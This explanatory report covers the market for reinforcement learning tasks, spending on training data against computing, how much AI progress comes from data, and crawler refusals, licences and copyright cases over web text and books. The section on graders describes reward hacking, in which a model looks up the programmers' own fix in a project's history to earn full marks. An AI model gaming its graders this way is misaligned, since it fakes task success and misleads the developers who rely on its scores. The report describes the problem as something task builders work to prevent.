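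The gains from reinforcement learning may not continue at this rate. Developers could multiply the computing power they spent on it quickly because it began as a small share of their budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share. It also works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes much weaker results on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For work like this, developers still depend on people to write the tasks and judge the answers.

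## Tasks and demonstrations made to order: interviews, prices and limits

Reinforcement learning needs problems that a model can attempt and a grader can score. Few people had published their work in that form, so developers pay others to create such problems, and a large industry has grown to fill their orders.

Most of the contracts are confidential, and the best public account is based on interviews. For Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at leading laboratories, smaller laboratories and startups that sell training tasks, nine in calls and nine in writing. All are anonymous, and the sellers among them benefit if buyers believe good tasks are scarce.

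### From prompt to model update

A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a computer that holds a software project's files. It determines what a model can do there (click, type, run code) and what happens as a result. Each task has a prompt that describes the goal and a grader that scores the attempt. One spreadsheet copy can support hundreds of tasks, but a software project often supports only one.

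Suppose a calendar program miscounts the days in leap years, and a developer wants to train a model on fixing that bug. The training has four steps:

1. The environment loads the program as it stood before its programmers fixed the bug, and the model receives a prompt that describes the fault.
2. The model reads the files, edits the code, runs it and decides when it has finished. It makes 64 separate attempts, which differ because a model's choices are partly random.
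3. The grader runs the project's own tests. An attempt scores 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass. Otherwise it scores 0.
4. The training program compares each score with the average. If 16 of the 64 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success stands 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. The program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the choices made in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

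Because the last step compares each score with the average, the difficulty of a task matters a great deal. If all 64 attempts fail, or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that no model solves may be impossible, so careful builders have a second expert solve it without seeing the answer. Once a model passes about 70% of the time, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

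Graders cause the most trouble. The project's history may contain the programmers' own fix, and a model that looks it up gets full marks, so training reinforces looking up answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. Interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality of a good environment, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said that checking a task for it takes "many many iterations". A clumsy fix that works also passes the same tests as a well-designed one.

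Developers can also train models directly on successful attempts, using them as demonstrations. According to one founder, laboratories that trail the leaders prefer this approach because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

### How builders make the tasks

Much of the work of making programming tasks is automatic. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how the builders of SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks, started with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from 30,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept only changes that the project had accepted, that came with a clear description of the problem and that added or altered tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and a program confirmed that at least one test failed before the human fix and passed after it. This left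 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original pull requests.

Builders can get many more tasks by having a model plant bugs in working code and keeping each bug that breaks at least one test. A developer with access to private code can apply both methods to it. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups just for their code, which suggests that good public projects are already heavily used. The quantities are small compared with those in pretraining. DeepSeek used 24,667 GitHub tasks to train its V3.2 model.

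Accounting, medicine and law have no public archive like GitHub, so engineers build a copy of the software, and then professionals in the field write the tasks and expected solutions. Where no program can check an answer, they also write a rubric, a list of points that another model uses to grade the work. Barber and Denain found that demand was growing fastest for office work of this kind, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Mathematics may be shrinking as a share of orders, because its problems are cheap to make and, one founder said, mathematical skill carries over less well to other work.

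Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* lists 29 public tests of AI agents and finds that only 208 of 923 American occupations have a task with at least five test questions. These include 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells such tests, and its map leaves out any that laboratories have built privately, so the true gap is probably smaller.

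### Prices and quality control

The website price in the table comes from Kourabi and Patel and the others from the interviews.

| What a developer buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
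| A contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

These figures are rough, since the price of a faithful copy comes from one interviewee and the premium for exclusive use from two. But none of them is large for a company that trains frontier models. By Kourabi and Patel's account, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. These would cost about $2 million per hundred, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

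Mechanize, a startup that builds software tasks, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation to train on each task. That is more than even an expensive task usually costs, and 12 times the price of a cheap one. A developer who buys poor tasks to save money therefore wastes more on computation than it saves.

Most buyers know this but still struggle to get good tasks in large numbers. One founder called maintaining quality while growing the "number one bottleneck" and said that managing experts is harder than finding them. Supervisors have to check that contractors are qualified, keep them motivated and make sure they aren't using chatbots to do the writing. A researcher at one laboratory complained that many website copies are too buggy to train on. Another founder said that the company's revenue was limited only by how many tasks it could make at the required standard.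 A bigger budget relieves this shortage of good tasks only slowly.

### Suppliers and their customers

Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment service, has become one of the largest suppliers. It finds lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists and pays them to write tasks and judge answers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that its network has more than five million experts, and announces $750 million of new funding at a valuation of $20 billion. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Foody had earlier invested in Deeptune himself.

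The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports, from financial documents, that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. Sacra, a private research firm, estimates that sales were running at $3 billion a year by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. These are gross figures, and about two-thirds of the revenue goes to the contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, a Chinese summary of the documents by 茄子 (2026).

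About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so losing one of them hurts. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in the spring and hadn't resumed it by July. Mercor forecasts that these laboratories will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as ordinary companies begin to train models on their own work. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, quotes one of its investors, who argues that this will happen because open models are becoming good enough for companies to build on, though both Mercor and the investor have a financial interest in the prediction.

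Scale AI quickly lost customers in 2025 after Meta bought 49% of the company, in a deal that valued it at $29 billion. Google, Scale's largest customer, had set aside $200 million for human-annotated data that year but then planned to end the relationship, according to a Reuters report relayed by Verdict. Kourabi and Patel write that several other laboratories also mostly stopped buying from Scale, to keep Meta from seeing what data they wanted most. A laboratory's orders show rivals which skills it is trying to teach its next model.

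Scale AI survived, and in *Scale's next era* (2026) it calls 2025 its best year for revenue, with more than $1 billion of new business. *Scale's new CEO on life after the $14.5 billion Meta deal* (Heath, 2026) reports sales running at $1 billion a year. These totals include software applications as well as training data, so they don't show that the laboratories came back. Verdict puts Scale's 2024 revenue at $870 million, while Kourabi and Patel put it at more than $1.4 billion. Only the lower estimate is consistent with 2025 being a record year at a rate of about $1 billion a year.

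Surge, Scale's main rival at the time, gained from the departures. Edwin Chen, a former Google and Meta engineer, founded it in 2020 and funded its growth from its own sales. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported annual revenue above $1 billion and said the company was thought to be profitable. Moreau (2026), in *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI*, puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion.

Older data companies have changed what they sell. Turing now builds copies of websites and applications. Snorkel used to sell labelling tools to developers and now sells finished datasets. Investors recently valued it at more than $3.5 billion, according to 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场* in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Kourabi and Patel also counted more than 35 startups selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers.

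The buyers have more options. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment suppliers, often as a startup's first customer, to turn environments into a commodity and push prices down. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more, and is building its own team to manage human experts, which would save it the suppliers' margins. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs in general were bringing much more of the work in-house.

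A laboratory can't easily keep rivals from buying similar tasks. An exclusive contract keeps a particular task away from competitors, but the expert who wrote it can write another for someone else. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge also sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, and they credit those purchases with much of the improvement in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Zhipu's GLM-4.6. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor is also seeking Chinese model developers as clients. China has its own suppliers, but they are still small. Investors valued one of them at $1 billion on only $30 million of orders, according to The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

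### Data spending against computing

Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the year from September 2025, The Information reported at the time. Barber and Denain compared this with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2026, about double the 2025 figure. The ratio is about 5%, but it compares two different companies, and Anthropic was the smaller, so the share at either one may have been higher.

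Newer figures put Mercor's sales at an estimated $3 billion a year, Surge's at $1.4 billion and Scale's at about $1 billion, for a total of about $5.4 billion. These figures come from different dates, include sales to some customers that don't build models, and leave out smaller suppliers and the laboratories' own teams. Even so, the total is less than a third of what one laboratory planned to spend on research computing. Commitments for the coming years are also much larger for chips than for data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects training costs of nearly $440 billion by the end of the decade, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

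If an extra dollar spent on data improved models far more than an extra dollar spent on computing, developers would probably move money from chips to data until the advantage disappeared. They have moved only a little. This may be because data limits them less than computing does, or because extra money doesn't quickly buy good tasks, as the people who make the tasks report.

Spending on tasks and spending on computing also rise together, because a developer has to train on the tasks it buys. By Mechanize's estimate, training on each task takes $2,400 of computing. If tasks cost $2,000 each, $1 billion buys 500,000 of them, and training on them takes $1.2 billion of computing. If they cost $200 each, it buys five million, which take $12 billion. Spending on tasks could therefore exceed the computing used to train on them only if the average task cost more than $2,400, and pretraining adds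 further computing. A low ratio of data to computing spending is partly a result of how the training works, and would persist even if good tasks were hard to find.

The share going to data seems to be rising. Sacra's estimates imply that Mercor's sales grew fourfold in ten months, while OpenAI's research computing was due to double in a year. Mercor probably took some of this business from Scale and other suppliers, so total spending on data has grown more slowly.

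Mercor's map divides American jobs into 18,797 tasks. If a laboratory ordered 1,000 training problems for each task, the total of about 19 million would cost roughly $4 billion to $38 billion, plus about $45 billion for computing. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, and many of the tasks are physical and can't be done on a computer. But the total is small compared with what laboratories have committed to spend on chips, so money alone seems unlikely to stop them.

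### How much past progress came from data

Forecasters usually split AI progress into growth in computation and "algorithmic progress", meaning anything that lets a developer reach the same ability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the second term as probably a misnomer, because it includes better data.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by an AI researcher, argues that better data accounts for most of the progress credited to algorithms. Alibaba's Qwen 3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better, and the essay argues that the main difference is the training data. Qwen 3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages. The researcher admits to arguing from experience rather than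 measurement, and proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of computation.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares the gains from newer training text with those from newer model recipes. The team took one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and calculated how much less computation the newer versions needed to reach the same score. Newer text cut the computation by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

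The two savings overlap. Multiplied together they would come to about 44, but the newest recipe with the newest text needed only about 15 times less computation than the oldest pair. Data accounts for the larger saving either way, at least for models this small. Llama 3.1 405B used about four million times as much computation, and the team gives good reasons to expect a different result at that size. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of each page matters more, while a large one can absorb mediocre text without much harm. Many design improvements are also meant to keep enormous training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this objection. Its experiments suggest that design changes which help equally at every scale account for less than 10% of the total efficiency improvement by 2025,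 so most of the gain would not show up in small runs.

Most of the text collections in the experiment also come from the same Common Crawl archive, which limits further gains of this kind.

*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* uses a similar argument to explain why models are good at some things and poor at others. Programming has a rich public record, with more than a billion saved changes and 500 million accepted pull requests a year on public projects, along with the discussions around them. Scientific papers report results but seldom the failed experiments and arguments that led to them, and a model can't generate the missing part because checking it would take laboratory work. The task market also developed first in code and mathematics, which fits this explanation. But those are also the subjects in which a program can most easily grade an answer, so the pattern doesn't show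 that data is the cause.

The essay also suggests that expensive tasks give only a temporary lead. Once a laboratory sells access to a model, competitors can train on its answers and gain much of what the model learned from the tasks. A laboratory can prevent this by keeping its best model for internal use, but then it cannot sell access to that model.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* compares the use of paid experts to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which engineers wrote specialists' rules into software by hand, and takes this as a sign that models still lack something essential about learning. A more optimistic reading is that a company able to find a skill its models lack, order tasks for it and train on them could repeat the process for most jobs, even if its models never learn as efficiently as people. Which reading is right depends largely on how much of what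 models learn on one task carries over to others, and laboratories publish little about that.

### Could a data shortage stop AI from speeding up its own research?

Forethought considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and each software improvement helps them make the next, with no increase in computing power. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow this process but not stop it from accelerating.

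The amount of data matters least in this argument, because software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can run many experiments on the same text. Improving quality is harder. Developers have improved their data mainly by drawing on skill that people already had. They have filtered the web for good writing, hired former investment bankers to build financial models and turned existing software into practice problems. Forethought calls the best data obtainable this way the "human-quality ceiling". Above it, an AI system would have to create better examples than any that exist, by thinking for longer or by setting itself problems that are easier to check than to solve. This costs more, but Forethought expects the cost to rise by about the same proportion at every stage.

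Suppose three successive generations of AI would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months to develop, each three-quarters as long as the one before. If losing human experts makes every step 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months. Progress is slower but still accelerates. This assumes that development time is always multiplied by 1.5. If that multiplier grew by a third or more with each generation, the steps would stop getting shorter.

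Forethought's other worry is that models will have little to read about techniques that AI invents. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design they are built on, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and pieces of code. A new design would at first be described only in a few papers written by an AI, and models learn much less than people do from a few papers. An AI system might therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind them on methods it invented itself. Developers could have models write many varied texts about each new technique, or find training methods that need fewer examples. Forethought expects the two problems together to be fairly minor and would be surprised if they made the process take more than twice as long.

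The pretraining experiment can be used to check that limit. Newer recipes alone saved a factor of 1.24 a year, against 1.57 for recipes and text together. Because these savings compound, software progress in that experiment would have run at a little under half speed without better data, a slowdown already at the edge of what Forethought expects.

Forethought says that if software progress would be half as fast without growth in computing, the acceleration might very plausibly not happen at all. It counts that as a shortage of computing, but the same reasoning would apply if half of past progress came from data that could no longer improve. Forethought expects data to keep improving, but at greater expense, and notes that in many fields data is already close to the human ceiling, plausibly without a slowdown. The pretraining team also relays researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that an automated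 researcher could be good at choosing better text, because it can train on each version and compare the results.

The argument is weakest at the beginning, because it starts from the moment when AI matches human researchers, and Forethought concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay that moment. There is plenty of code to learn from but little data showing good judgement about which experiment to run next. If models carry over little from one graded task to another, developers might have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research. Forethought says this stage was not its focus, so its conclusion leaves open how soon any acceleration could begin.

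AI laboratories are unusually well placed to collect this data because the research happens on their own computers and the experts are their own employees. To automate accounting or medicine, they would have to persuade another company to share its records.

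## Audits, licences and court rulings on web text and books

Until about 2023, developers could collect text from the web without anyone's agreement. They ran a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies, or downloaded the copies that Common Crawl had made. Since then, many website owners have begun to refuse, companies have started selling them tools to enforce the refusal, and courts are deciding when a refusal has legal force. Epoch AI's estimate of the effective stock assumes that developers can read every page in Google's index, so these changes could shrink that stock.

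### How a website refuses a crawler

Each entry in a website's robots.txt file names a crawler and lists the pages it should not visit, with a single slash standing for the whole site. Crawlers that comply read the file first and skip those pages. Compliance is voluntary, because the server still sends pages to crawlers that ignore the file.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, trace the robots.txt convention to 1995 and explain why search engines obey it even though it isn't legally enforceable. The file steers crawlers away from useless pages, such as endless calendars, and protects sites from overload. Obeying it also gives site owners less reason to set traps for crawlers. Owners cooperated with search engines because search results bring them visitors, far more than a model trained on their pages does.

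Robots.txt is poorly suited to AI because site owners must name each crawler separately, and they can specify who may read a page but not for what purpose. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites had banned one of two crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise as its own, but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. A site's terms of service can be more precise, for example allowing search engines but prohibiting AI training. Most crawlers ignore these terms, although an owner may be able to sue over them.

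### What the audits measured

Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from, studied three public collections made from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They took the 2,000 websites that supply the most tokens to each collection, 3,950 distinct sites in all, and added 10,000 random sites from the ten million that appear in all three. They then used the Internet Archive's stored copies of web pages to recover each site's crawler rules and terms, month by month, from January 2016 to April 2024.

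The share of tokens in the three collections that came from sites completely blocking an AI crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and among large news sites from 3% to nearly 45%. The increase came directly after OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that site owners could use to refuse AI training. Restrictions in terms of service grew more gradually but cover between 45% and 55% of all tokens.

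These figures overstate what any one developer has lost, because the researchers counted a site as restricted if it banned at least one of seven organisations. The table shows how much the bans differ. Its last column comes from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), based on a check of the million most visited websites in September 2025.

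| Crawler | Share of tokens on C4's largest sites that ban it, April 2024 | Share of the top million websites that ban it, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 10.6% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Google, for AI training | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Google, for search | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The second study gives a small shop and a national newspaper equal weight, so its lower figures don't mean that sites eased their restrictions. Bans were still becoming more common in 2025, though a separate study summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) found that their growth had slowed after the first surge. A small but growing number of sites now explicitly invite AI crawlers.

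Popular and reliable sites are more likely to ban AI training crawlers. A quarter of the thousand most visited websites ban OpenAI's, compared with 4% of shopping sites. Among 3,668 news outlets, 34% ban it, including 55% of those that the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check considers highly factual and under 4% of those it considers least factual.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked for damage to the training data itself. By August 2025, websites had barred Common Crawl from pages that supplied more than 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The share of ordinary web text that passed the collection's automatic filter still rose slightly, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The filter judges whether a page is educational, not whether it is accurate or recent. In a larger collection, the share of text from highly factual news outlets,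 a measure closer to accuracy, fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025.

### How much sooner the text would run out

Longpre and colleagues warned that refusals on this scale could severely hamper developers' efforts to train on more data. The forecasting method gives a way to check. If demand grows 2.7 times a year and a share s of the stock disappears, the remaining text runs out earlier by

ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln 2.7 years

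The table applies this to the shares from the 2024 audit, on the assumption that the three collections resemble the whole usable web.

| What developers lose | Share of text | Text runs out earlier by |
|---|---|---|
| Every site that bans an AI crawler in robots.txt | 5–7% | 3–4 weeks |
| The same, if all sites refused as often as the largest | 20–33% | 3–5 months |
| Every site with restrictive terms of service | 45–55% | 7–10 months |

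If growth is slower, at the roughly 1.5 times a year that disclosed models suggest, the last row becomes a year and a half to two years. Refusals therefore affect the quantity of available text less than growing demand does, and MAI-Thinking-1 is competitive even though Microsoft AI obeyed robots.txt. A new ban also applies only to future visits, and anyone can still download Common Crawl's older copies of the same pages.

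The more serious loss is new human writing. News outlets, forums and social media publish much of it, and they are the sites that refuse access most often. Meanwhile, more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT appeared show significant signs of AI authorship, according to a Pew Research Center analysis cited in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026). Developers who want recent human text therefore have fewer pages to choose from, and more of those pages are closed to them.

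How much this hurts a chatbot's performance is uncertain. Longpre and colleagues compared the largest C4 sites with a sample of real ChatGPT conversations. News made up nearly 40% of the sites' text but under 1% of users' requests. More than 30% of the conversations included requests for creative writing, which the web collections contain little of. The conversations came from one technical website in 2023 and 2024, so the users were probably unusual. A model also learns facts and vocabulary from news articles and uses them to answer other questions.

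### From requests to locked doors

Most of the large developers appear to obey robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two 2025 tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed websites' instructions. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises a study that found only moderate compliance, partly because some bots pretend to be well-known crawlers. Researchers who set up servers to monitor visiting bots found that compliance varied by type of bot.

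OpenAI uses one crawler to collect training data and another to fetch pages when a ChatGPT user asks about them, and many sites ban only the first. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that the fetched text may still enter the training data if a developer trains on users' conversations.

Some site owners therefore now block crawlers instead of trusting them to comply voluntarily. Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, so it can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. In July 2025 Cloudflare announced that AI crawlers would need the owner's permission. A year later, in *Your site, your rules* (2026), it replaced the single block with separate controls for bots that index pages for search, bots that act for a user in real time and bots that collect training data. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare (2026) has by default blocked the last two kinds on pages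 with advertisements for sites new to its network, while still admitting search crawlers.

Default settings matter because owners of small sites rarely write their own rules for crawlers. In the 2024 audit, 38% of the 100 largest sites had a restrictive robots.txt, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen sites. Cloudflare now blocks AI crawlers by default for new customers, some of whom may never have thought about AI training.

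Google uses the same crawler to gather pages for both search and AI. The Decoder (2026) reported that Cloudflare would apply the strictest relevant rule to such a crawler, so a site that refused training would also have disappeared from Google's results. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* concluded that the plan favoured companies with separate crawlers for each purpose, such as OpenAI. On the day the defaults took effect, however, Cloudflare announced in *Have it both ways* (2026) an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse training and still appear in the three companies' search results. The same crawlers still read the pages, so site owners depend on these companies to keep the text out of training.

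### Licences and what their prices mean

Owners who can block AI crawlers can also sell access to their content. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* used robots.txt to admit OpenAI's crawlers while blocking those of other AI companies. The researchers attribute this to licensing agreements. Reddit has a similar arrangement with Google, which gets Reddit's posts through a direct data connection.

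Cloudflare is trying to open this market to smaller sites. In one scheme, still in a closed trial in September 2026, a crawler that requests a page is sent a price and gets the page only if its operator pays. A second, Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026), charges for use instead of visits. Cloudflare bills AI companies and pays publishers based on the companies' own reports of when they use a publisher's work.

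Sellers are also licensing different uses of a text separately. Princeton University Press recently let AI research products look up passages in selected books but withheld the right to train on them. This kind of lookup, called retrieval, can bring in money every time someone asks a question, whereas a developer may need the text only once for training and then has little reason to pay again.

A high licence price doesn't prove that text is scarce, because the buyer also gets a clean, current feed and protection from a lawsuit, and that protection may be worth more than the text. Much of the value of these deals therefore depends on the courts. If they decide that developers may train on any page they can read, licence prices should fall towards the price of access alone, even though the supply of text hasn't changed.

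### Books and fair use in American courts

American copyright law allows copying without permission when the use is fair. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Developers rely mainly on purpose, arguing that a model learns patterns from a book and doesn't republish it, while authors rely mainly on the effect on the market.

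In June 2025, in a suit that authors had brought against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on their books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). On that reasoning, a developer can buy a book and train on it without asking the author, so the supply of books depends more on money and scanning equipment than on consent. Anthropic's summary of its training data lists "acquired physical texts".

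Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the deal in July 2026. The judge had ruled for Anthropic on training, and its legal exposure came from the piracy. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, nevertheless calls the settlement a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material. A leading laboratory, unlike a small developer that had used the same pirated books, can treat the sum as a cost of doing business, since it is about 0.2% of Anthropic's computing commitments.

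Another judge ruled for Meta the same month, in Kadrey v. Meta. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, both judges ruled only on the evidence before them, so another author with better evidence of lost sales could still win. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, described the fair-use question as unsettled in November 2026.

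A federal appeals court has since ruled against a developer, though the facts were unusual. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors summarize the points of law in each judgment in short headnotes. A startup called ROSS wanted to build a rival search engine. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 practice memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and ROSS trained its software on the memos.

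On 29 September 2026 Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for a unanimous court that ROSS's copying of Thomson Reuters' headnotes was not fair use. ROSS had copied them for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters, to compete with it directly, and some law firms had switched to ROSS. She called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's software returned existing passages rather than writing new text.

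Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, predicts that the reasoning will carry over to chatbots. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the headnotes shouldn't have been protected, because copyright doesn't cover wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The ruling is most dangerous for developers who copy a specialist's work to replace that specialist. A general model trained on billions of pages competes less directly with any one of them, although it may compete slightly with many.

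That argument is central to the suit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI in December 2023. The *Times* and other news publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). American law normally sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work, so the total would be at least about $8.1 billion if every claim succeeded. It is likely to be smaller, because the judge has already narrowed the claims twice.

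In September 2026 the US Justice Department sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. OpenAI has published excerpts from this filing and 19 others that support its position. Several dispute the theory of market dilution, which holds that large amounts of machine-written work harm authors even when none of it copies them. OpenAI chose the excerpts and included none that support the publishers.

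It also left out a filing by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side. The foundation considers training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. If the judge agrees, publishers could charge for retrieval but not for training, and developers could keep training on any article they can lawfully access.

### Suing over access instead of copying

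Some owners now sue on grounds other than copyright. Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that Anthropic's bots visited Reddit more than 100,000 times to collect posts for training Claude. Its five claims are all under state law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with its servers, interference with its agreements with users, and unfair competition. Fair use is a defence against copyright claims, so it doesn't help against these.

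Anthropic tried to move Reddit's case to federal court by arguing that it was about copyright. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent it back to state court. A state claim survives if it protects something different from copyright, and she found that Reddit's claims concerned how Anthropic had entered the site and what it had promised. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, notes that Anthropic's lawyer accepted that Reddit's user agreement admits bots but prohibits scraping, and that he called the alleged contract "an allegation of a bargain". No court has yet decided whether Anthropic broke it.

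If Reddit wins, crawler operators could have a practical reason to avoid many other sites too. Between 45% and 55% of the tokens in the audited collections come from sites with some restriction in their terms of service. For most owners, the hard part would be showing that a crawler had agreed to those terms.

Reddit's second suit alleges that SerpApi, which sells data from Google's results pages, took Reddit posts from those pages and supplied them to Perplexity, an AI search company. In July 2026 a Manhattan judge let most of the case go ahead, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. The same month another judge dismissed Google's similar suit against SerpApi but allowed Google to refile it. Masnick (2026) objects to Reddit's suit on the grounds that Reddit's users, not Reddit, hold the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi copied from Google.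 Both suits rely on a law against breaking through technical locks, and Canadian news publishers also made claims under it when they sued Anthropic in October.

These cases make a paywall or login more valuable to owners than a copyright notice, because a developer who wins on fair use still needs lawful access to the text.

### Europe gives refusals legal weight

Since 2019, EU copyright law has had an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. It lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for this purpose, unless the rights holder has reserved the works. For online text, the reservation must be in a form that software can read. A refusal in the right format therefore has legal force that an American robots.txt file lacks.

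On 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's highest court, in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, that training a language model does copy works but that the exception covers it. The court often follows an Advocate General's advice but doesn't have to. A Hungarian publisher had brought the case over Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but he analysed them anyway.

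He was less favourable to chatbots that look up articles. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that an answer may infringe if it lets readers skip the article, and that copying text from behind a paywall may also infringe. Anyone remains free to use the facts in an article. If the court agrees, European publishers will have much the same position that Wikimedia proposes in New York, plus a right to refuse training in advance. Most European text would stay available to developers, except where owners had reserved it.

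### Who ends up with the text

Developers who crawled the web widely before mid-2023 keep their copies even where sites have since banned crawling. Common Crawl's much smaller archive gives newcomers only part of this advantage. The advantage shrinks as the copies age, and the small shares in the audits suggest that it was never large for general text. It is greater for forums and news, where many of the best sites are now closed to newcomers.

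Google has better access to web text than its rivals because sites need its search engine. Only 4% of the top million websites block its search crawler, while 10.6% block OpenAI's training crawler. Even if Google honours every refusal to allow training, it can still use those pages to answer questions in search, where publishers have less bargaining power because refusing could lose them visitors.

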